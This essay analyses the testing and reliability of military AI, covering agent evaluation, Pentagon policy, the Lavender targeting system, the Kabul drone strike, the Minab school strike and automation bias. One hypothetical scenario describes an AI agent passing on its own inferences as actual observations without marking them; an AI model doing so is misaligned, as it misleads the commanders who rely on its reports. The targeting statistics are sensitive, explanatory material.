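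*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) finds a similar weakness in the Pentagon's scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. An AI model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey want separate checks on the data, on the people who will use the system and on the evidence for its reliability. They expect that this evidence may require thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. Under the exact form of the rule, a single successful demonstration rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

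One objection is that armies don't hold people to this standard. No gunner has to pass 30,000 trials, and some would certainly fail. If a weapon makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would replace, waiting for proof that it is nearly perfect could cause more wrongful deaths. This is a serious objection, but showing that the weapon makes fewer mistakes requires comparing error rates under the same conditions, which also takes large samples. Commanders also have long experience of how soldiers go wrong, and a fault in a classifier, unlike one tired gunner's mistake, is present in every weapon that carries the same software.

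Testers can reduce the amount of testing needed by limiting what the weapon can do. If it can fire only at fast, incoming objects inside a marked area of sea, they have fewer kinds of encounter to sample, and physical limits rule out some wrongful attacks without any need for statistics. A machine learning system is also least likely to encounter something entirely new in this kind of task.

### Why one run of an AI agent proves little

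In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. That August, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken. They did not measure how often any fielded agent fails.

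An agent works through a chain of steps in which each output affects the next. It may search a database, read the result, choose another source and then draft a plan, so a small difference at the start can lead to a different plan at the end. Stadelmann and colleagues calculate how errors accumulate in a simpler case. A system that classifies 95 per cent of image patches correctly, and must examine 30 patches to inspect one large item, has a 78.5 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong. The same calculation would apply to an agent that took 30 steps with the same accuracy at each, if its errors were independent and it never corrected any. Real agents sometimes repair a mistake and sometimes build on it, so their overall reliability is hard to calculate from the reliability of each step.

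A single run is therefore weak evidence about an agent. If it produces an acceptable plan, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the agent's rate of acceptable plans is only 5 per cent. Ten acceptable plans in ten independent runs raise that bound to about 74 per cent. Richard and colleagues imagine two headquarters staffs that give the same planning system the same problem and receive different options, although neither staff has made a mistake. Language models have also given inconsistent answers in simulated nuclear crises. Testers have to measure how widely a system's plans vary as well as whether any one plan is good.

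Repeated runs can measure that variation for one scenario, one set of tools and one starting state, but even a hundred of them can't show how the agent will handle a different scenario. The runs also may not be independent. If an agent keeps notes from one run to the next, an early misunderstanding can affect all the later runs, and the usual formulas will then give too narrow a range, as they did for video frames of the same vehicle.

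If testers wipe the agent's memory before each run, they test a blank agent, while the one in service may have weeks of notes. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent tracks ships at sea across officers' shifts. It passes on its own inferences along with actual observations without marking which is which. Its behaviour changes as the notes build up, but the software version stays the same, so current practice doesn't require a new test.

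Testers must also check how an agent arrived at its plan, since a good plan may follow from an unauthorised action. Even sorting the tests into types is difficult. Richard and colleagues describe two proposals that each reassign one unit. One moves a maintenance team between support areas, and the other removes the force screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A standard method might put both in the same category and test only one.

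The paper concludes that current methods can't support a broad claim that an agent is reliable in command, but could support narrower claims as the methods mature. Testers might, for example, establish that an agent with a fixed set of tools, operating in a defined area for no more than a day, breaks a given rule in fewer than one run in a hundred. Richard and colleagues would set conditions under which such evidence expires and continue to collect it after deployment. This sensibly limits what a test has to prove, but commanders would have to withdraw an agent when its evidence expires, perhaps in the middle of a campaign.

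The companies that build the underlying models also have trouble testing them. Richard and colleagues cite failures in evaluation programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, considers current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on testing autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It calls for realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt, and for new tests when a system changes, for instance through further machine learning. The department said when it published the 2023 version that senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless a weapon is exempt. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote in a letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's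 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), that these procedures should ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical limit, allow people to stop them and withstand an enemy's manipulation.

The directive is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it sets no limit on how many are acceptable. Officials can therefore demand more evidence for a drone over a city than for a missile defence system at sea, but two weapons can also pass on very different amounts of evidence. Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive, because its rules concern weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

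On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology. In his letter, Gallego (2026) warned about the risks of a rapid revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

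Programme staff have to turn the revised text into plans and contracts, whatever its wording. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI project through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found that the core guidance on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance declines was weak or missing. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but local offices must find and interpret them.

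The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which could be a good sign, since testing is supposed to find risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although some of the ten projects were still at an early stage. By February, the office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had hired three of the ten people it was allowed to hire.

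## Ambiguous evidence about who is a combatant

A drone camera shows two men digging beside a road at night. In a country with an insurgency, they may be burying a bomb or repairing the road. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* points out that road crews in some hot countries work after dark to avoid the heat. If both activities look the same from the air, a classifier can't tell them apart, however many examples it has learned from.

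### Why more examples do not remove the error

Suppose that 30 per cent of the night-time diggers in a province are laying bombs and that nothing in the video distinguishes them from the rest. The best possible classifier gives every digger a score of 0.3. If it has to pick one answer, it makes the fewest mistakes by always choosing "road crew", and it is then wrong 30 per cent of the time. More generally, let x be everything the sensor recorded about a person and p(x) the probability that somebody with that record is a combatant. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

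average of min[p(x), 1 − p(x)]

over all the people it examines. Statisticians call this the irreducible error. A real classifier makes further mistakes because it learned from a limited number of examples, and more examples reduce only those. With 20 labelled videos, six of them showing bomb-layers, engineers could put the share of bomb-layers only somewhere between about 15 and 52 per cent. With 20,000 videos they could put it between 29 and 31 per cent, but they would know nothing more about the two men on the screen.

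Probasco and colleagues think a question such as where an enemy will move next has some of the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Thousands of tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but they don't help anyone predict the next toss.

The error is irreducible only for a given kind of evidence. A call to the roads ministry might show whether the people in a drone video are a road crew or fighters, and so might waiting to see whether a lorry arrives with asphalt. An air force therefore needs a different source of information or more time, rather than more of the same video. It may get neither, and fighters who know which signs would mark them as targets have good reason to imitate a road crew.

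### From a legal question to a measurable proxy

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said in a statement to The Guardian that, under the law of armed conflict, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group or directly participates in hostilities. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian under that law.

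No sensor measures whether someone belongs to an armed group or takes part in fighting, so targeting software relies on proxies, measurable traits that tend to go along with being a fighter. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave several examples in a 2021 book published under a pen name. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) lists three of them: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

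A proxy records a behaviour but not the reason for it. A militant may change his phone to avoid surveillance, but Just Security notes that civilians in Gaza often change numbers because they have lost their phone or service in the fighting. War can therefore make a proxy much weaker. As a hypothetical example, if 40 per cent of militants and 4 per cent of civilians change phones within a few months in peacetime, and one adult in a hundred is a militant, Bayes' rule raises the probability that someone with a new phone is a militant from 1 to about 9 per cent. If war pushes the shares to 60 and 40 per cent, the probability rises only to about 1.5 per cent. A classifier trained on the peacetime records would still treat the new phone as strong evidence.

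Proxies also obscure what a person does. One of +972 Magazine's sources asked whether "Hamas operative" covered a man who helped the group without pay, or one who had left it. Someone has to decide this before training, because the decision determines the labels. Another source, who had worked with the military's data scientists, said they used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A classifier trained on such labels will flag people who communicate like civil defence workers.

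The labels also cover only a small part of the population. In an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe the Israeli method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software has a few confirmed militants and a large number of people whose status nobody has established, and it rates everyone by their similarity to the confirmed cases. In the standard form of this method, the classifier estimates

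s(x) = c × p(x)

where s(x) is the probability that a person with record x is among the confirmed cases and c is the share of all militants who are. Engineers need a value for c to turn the score into a probability. The formula also assumes that the confirmed militants are a random sample of all militants. That is doubtful here, because a senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and they were the people the system was meant to find.

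### The targeting calculation

Even a proxy that works fairly well can produce mostly false positives. Take a population of 100,000 adults, of whom 1 per cent, or 1,000, are combatants. A system finds 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

- combatants flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- others flagged: 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950
- share of flags that are correct: 900 / 5,850, or about 15 per cent

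To make 90 per cent of its flags correct while still finding 900 combatants, the system could wrongly flag only 100 of the 99,000 non-combatants. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, so the system would have to make one-fiftieth as many false alarms.

A second check helps only if it uses information that the first one lacked. If all the combatants are men and half of the people wrongly flagged are women, checking each person's sex removes 2,475 mistakes. The share of correct flags then rises from 15 to 27 per cent, but every wrongly flagged man stays on the list.

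### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an article based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. According to the sources, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, only to confirm that the target was male. Two sources said the army allowed strikes on junior operatives to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians each. Many of these strikes hit family homes at night.

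Staff sampled people whom Lavender had already flagged, so the 90 per cent figure corresponds to the 15 per cent in the calculation above. It does not measure the share of combatants Lavender found. On this account, Lavender largely avoided the base-rate problem. If 3,700 of the 37,000 were mistakes, it wrongly flagged about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

The way staff checked the sample is a better reason to doubt the figure than the sample's size. If they checked 300 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 86 to 93 per cent, which is fairly narrow. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification. They may also have relied on the same phone records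 as Lavender. A senior officer said Lavender's most common mistakes came from militants who had given their phones to a son, a brother or someone else, and a check against the same records could easily miss those mistakes.

The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Officers told +972 Magazine that they lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets. Suppose 95 per cent of the 20,000 people with the highest ratings were militants, and a lower threshold added another 17,000 people, 60 per cent of them militants. The share of militants on the whole list would fall to 79 per cent, and nearly 8,000 people would be on it wrongly.

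The IDF denied the central claims. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts must independently verify each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF also said that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage and slides, he described a tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said that officers then set the threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had such a tool, but not of how carefully analysts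 reviewed its output in the war.

Later work has supported parts of the account but has not established the error rate. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) describes a separate investigation that drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews. That investigation traced the broader authority to strike to an order of 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The IDF acknowledges numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to weigh each strike. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the one-in-ten error figure comes from an account of an internal assessment, not from an independent audit.

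In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database that named 47,653 operatives and listed about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably dead. The figures came from an internal army document of May 2025, when Gaza's reported death toll was about 53,000, and the outlets concluded that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Israel Hayom (2025) rejected this reading. The conclusion holds only if the database named almost every fighter who died. If many were missing from it, the civilian share was lower, and nobody outside the military can check how complete the database is.

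The documentary *NAZA* (2026), by the journalist behind the original report, added testimony from 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the witnesses mostly speak about different subjects, so they corroborate one another less than their number suggests. In JNS's *IDF rejects 'NAZA' claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, the IDF repeats that Lavender only assists analysts and argues that intelligence staff see just the early stages of planning. The film-makers reply that some of their sources took part in final authorisations. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender systematically violated international law, but they rely largely on the same journalism, so their work does not independently confirm the figures.

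### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children, all civilians. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, a strike cell in Qatar had taken Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a possible threat and followed his car around the city. No machine-learning system identified the target. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found that the team erred mainly in how it interpreted intelligence and eight hours of the car's movements. The investigators blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of law. They stressed that an attack three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians.

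Eight hours of surveillance is a lot of data, but it could not settle the question if an aid worker's errands looked much like a bomber's. In Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under both explanations leaves the probability unchanged, however often it recurs. Confirmation bias makes such observations count as evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a suspicion of one in a thousand and treats each ambiguous stop as twice as likely for a bomber as for an innocent driver. After ten stops the odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the analyst thinks it about an even chance that the driver is a bomber. The correct figure is still one in a thousand. (The numbers are illustrative, as the full report is classified.)

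The team also made a simpler mistake. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. Software that detects people might have helped here.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, told reporters that he had found an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees and argues that his account raises doubts about the programme's basic methods. Although the time pressure in Kabul was unusual, it was common practice to infer intent from a person's movements.

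### Setting the threshold is a value judgement

The calculation above used one threshold. The next table adds two stricter ones for the same imaginary system and the same 100,000 adults.

| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| Middle | 700 | 990 | 41% |
| Low | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 200 more combatants but wrongly flags 891 more people, between four and five for each extra combatant. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 200 but wrongly flags nearly 20 people for each. As with the launcher classifier, good data can be used to estimate these ratios but not to determine which of them is acceptable. The legal presumption of civilian status rules out a careless choice, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so an officer or official has to decide.

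According to the sources on Lavender, officers set the threshold partly by how many strikes the air force could carry out. One told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. Rehak says that officers lowered the threshold whenever jets were still available, and he concludes that the ratings never really justified the strikes. That conclusion doesn't follow from this alone. If everyone above a fixed minimum rating is a lawful target, moving down the list as aircraft become free is ordinary prioritising. But lowering the minimum itself because jets are available is indefensible, since their number has no bearing on whether a man is a fighter. The officer's account suggests that the minimum did move, since he said the definition of an operative was sometimes broad enough to include police and civil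 defence staff.

The permitted number of civilian deaths is another such threshold. One officer said the number fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks on family homes difficult, and then rose again. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces this use of numbers in targeting back to the Vietnam War, well before machine learning.

### Does a machine only need to do better than people?

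Defenders of these systems reply that people also misread ambiguous evidence, as they did in Kabul, and that a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than they do. A senior officer who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* reports an opinion piece in which the researcher Amy Neustein argues that human targeting has its own errors and biases, and that without automation Israel, short of time, might have used less precise methods.

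This is partly right, because a well-built classifier would not treat ten uninformative stops as ten pieces of evidence or act out of revenge. But given the same evidence, it has the same irreducible error as a person, so its advantage is limited to mistakes that people could have avoided. It has no advantage if its training labels came from analysts with the biases it is supposed to correct.

Nobody has published the comparison needed for the argument, in which analysts and software judge the same cases and someone then independently establishes the truth. The reported test of Lavender can't take its place, because human judgement was the standard of correctness.

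People can also wait for more evidence, ask another source or decide that they don't know enough. According to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, staff in earlier Israeli operations discussed whether a person was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser then signed off on the decision. A fair comparison is between that whole procedure and the automated one, taking into account the checks that officers drop to save time.

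Without Lavender, the army would probably not have struck many of the junior suspects at all. The sources told +972 Magazine that the army turned to automation because analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of people individually. Automation can therefore lead to many more wrongful attacks even if it lowers the error rate. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief, said that AI had raised target production in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. He was describing a different system, which proposes buildings, and counting targets rather than strikes. But if people were wrong about 20 per cent of 50 targets, they would make 10 mistakes a year, while a machine that was wrong about 10 per cent of 100 targets a day would make 3,650. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons and civilian harm, says the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation.

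Neustein's side can answer that making more correct strikes also has value and may shorten the war. Whether that outweighs the additional mistakes depends on what each correct strike achieves. One of +972 Magazine's sources thought the junior operatives had so little military importance that he called them "garbage targets".

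## Outdated data and misplaced reliance: the Minab school strike

The evidence about the school at Minab, in southern Iran, was much clearer than a drone video of two men digging beside a road. The building had brightly painted walls and a sports pitch, and the school had been online for years. But an American military database still listed it as part of a naval base. US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed it during morning lessons on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran.

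Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times also ran it as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2013, satellite images showed the school building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Images from 2016 showed a fence separating the school from the compound and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the watchtowers were gone and the walls were now blue and pink. The IRGC kept its naval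 base next door, less than 100 yards away according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the label, kept listing the building as military. The agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report in the Oman Observer.

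The age of the images is less certain. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. That would date them to around 2019, yet commercial images from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. Either the officials' images were older than the commercial ones, or they did show a school and nobody recognised it, in which case newer images alone would not have helped.

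Before the war, analysts began updating their records but did not finish. CNN reported in July that they started with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones largely unverified. It makes sense to check launchers first if they move every night, but the use of a fixed building can also change. CNN's sources also described a more deliberate failure, in which senior commanders set aside alerts from the Pentagon's target-development platform that information needed rechecking (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to KEYT, a local broadcaster that carried CNN's text.

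The site then went into the Maven Smart System with its old label. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 streams of data and helps staff choose, rank and plan strikes. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists, and Bloomberg reports that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. The officials who described this expectation did not make clear why staff held it.

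Centcom's civilian harm mitigation team did not review the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve it. The Pentagon had built up such teams after the Kabul drone strike of 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme that began in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and ended in 2025 under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Bloomberg's sources say he cut the staff by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. Such reviews were customary but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

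American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The missiles hit the school at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began, according to Iranian officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg reports that there were two missiles, while Just Security reports three.

### The death toll and the unreleased inquiry

Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 182. Bloomberg reports more than 150 and NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) at least 156, both including at least 123 children. Just Security reports at least 165 dead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175. Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 teachers, which adds up to 182, the total in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Some of the confusion may arise because Livingstone gives 168 as the minimum for all deaths, while Iranian state media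 give it as the number of children killed.

The Pentagon had not released its inquiry when Bloomberg's investigation appeared, although officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The report was still secret in mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, though the date had not been finally decided. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would press the Pentagon to hand it over.

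### What is known about Maven's part

No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing indicates its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

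Maven did not discover the site, which was probably on a target list that Centcom had built up over decades. Albergotti (2026) says in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. But Maven also affects which known sites get attacked first. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Nobody has explained publicly how Maven ranked the Minab compound.

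Early suspicion also fell on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Defense One (2026) rejects this framing because Claude is one component of the larger Maven system. Albergotti says Claude was used to scan and summarise documents. A summary of the DIA's record would presumably have repeated the wrong label, but no published account establishes that Claude handled that record.

Just Security raises the possibility that Maven "laundered" the error by making an old label look like a fresh analytical finding once it appeared in a modern targeting system. This is plausible but unproven. The software could have done this without malfunctioning, just by displaying what the DIA had supplied.

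### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can produce two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, which is what staff did when they accepted Maven's. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, which is what staff did when they took the absence of a flag to mean the record was current.

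The chance that an unflagged record is out of date depends on what the software checks. Suppose that 5 per cent of records are out of date, and that a tool catches 80 per cent of those and never flags a current one. By Bayes' rule, a record without a flag has about a 1 per cent chance of being out of date. If the tool does not check for old records at all, the chance is still 5 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a user who is mistaken about what the tool checks will misjudge the risk by a factor of about five.

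Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested errors of omission in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students carried out a simulated flight task with gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that prompted them when they needed to act. When the aid failed to prompt them about events shown on the gauges, students who had it missed about 41 per cent of those events, compared with about 3 per cent for students who had only the gauges.

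*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a much larger experiment in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, people in the test groups received advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system. Descriptions of the adviser's competence varied. Participants could then change their answer, and the main measure was how often they did.

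People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

These results suggest that a short introductory course could leave officers more prone to automation bias than no course, and that the remedy is more training. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences, and changing an answer after good advice isn't a mistake. The experiment also tested how people respond to advice, so it is weaker evidence about those who expected a warning that never came.

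### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Trained soldiers make such errors too. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces used the Patriot, an air defence system that classifies incoming objects and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

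The Patriot used rules written by people, not machine learning. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

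Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. In the period the board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. At that ratio, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to put a friendly aircraft in danger.

The Patriot crew near Kuwait had a better excuse than the planners of the Minab strike. If the Tornado had been a missile, the crew could have died waiting for more information. But the school was on a list of fixed sites, and its walls had been visible in satellite images for years.

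### How speed turns approval into a formality

If a proper check of one fixed target takes two hours, enough to compare old and recent images, search public sources for the site, and call the analyst who last wrote about it, then checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours. That is five weeks of full-time work for the ten people on Centcom's civilian-harm team before the cuts, and about a year for the one person left afterward. Even the full team would have needed to start early or have a way to pick out the riskiest sites.

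If ten reviewers have only 12 hours for the whole list, each target gets just over seven minutes. That is enough time to check that the coordinates match the label, but not that the label is true. An officer can sign every form and add almost nothing to the decision, much like the officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suspects.

Reviewers also lose the habit of checking when they rarely find anything. If five records in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who carefully examines 50 has about a 78 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. A colleague who approves 50 without looking will usually appear to have done equally well. After a few hundred uneventful approvals, a reviewer under pressure has good reason to think careful checks waste time.

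Each target passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If four reviewers each independently caught half of all wrong records, only one in 16 would get past them all. But if all four relied on the same DIA entry, they could all miss the same school. Just Security makes this point about the lawyers, whose review would not have exposed an error in the classification it relied on. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the use of multiple intelligence sources among the improvements American forces had made in recent years.

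Time pressure makes each of these problems worse, and Maven lets commanders add to it. According to Air Force Times, the system classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages in near real time. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti that there is a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". If software prepares a target list in minutes and people need weeks to check it, the obvious way to save time is to check less.

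### Did people fail, or did AI-driven speed remove the checks?

Albergotti argued in March that people were to blame, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake because it can read far more than a human team. Analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images or to add public information to the database, although even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. In the New York Times report from the same month, officials also said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Similarly, an outdated map reportedly led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, before such software existed.

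Bloomberg's sources put more weight on speed and on trust in Maven. They had worked on the full inquiry, and their account came six months after Albergotti's. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the officials in March were discussing whether technology had produced the error, while those in September were also discussing why nobody caught it.

The wrong label clearly came from people, and it was years old when Maven received it. If planners had worked to the same deadline without Maven, the label would still have been wrong and commanders could still have ignored the alerts. But the planners could hardly have prepared so many targets so fast, and a shorter list might have omitted the school or given them more time to look at it. The speed was a political choice that software made easier to carry out. The Free Press Journal reported that Laurie Blank, a former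 special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets differs from an emergency, especially "when the operations are launched by choice".

The evidence that staff relied too much on Maven is weaker than the evidence of haste. Nobody has said how many people expected it to flag old intelligence, or which checks they skipped as a result. There are also some signs that software worked. CNN's sources say that automatic alerts appeared and commanders bypassed them, while another surveillance tool detected the changes at the compound but its finding never reached the main database. Both accounts could be true if senior officers set the alerts aside and staff later in the process were reassured by the lack of warnings, but no published account confirms this.

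Nearly everyone who has commented has a stake in what gets blamed for the strike. Palantir wants to sell Maven, and officers who approved the target may prefer to blame software or staff cuts. A former CIA director said at an NDTV conference that "a human" had decided, with help from AI. Staff could still have relied too much on AI in making that decision, although NDTV presented the remark as a rejection of that claim.

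Whichever explanation is right, the law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile that duty with the use of data this old on a fixed site visible in commercial images. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians, Hindustan Times reports. Just Security had earlier thought a war-crimes prosecution unlikely without evidence of intent. The alerts that CNN described do not settle the question of intent, because they indicated that the records were old but not that the building was a school.

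### Software that re-checks the intelligence

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for contradictions or reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no published figures on how many anomalies they caught or missed, or how many valid targets they flagged by mistake.

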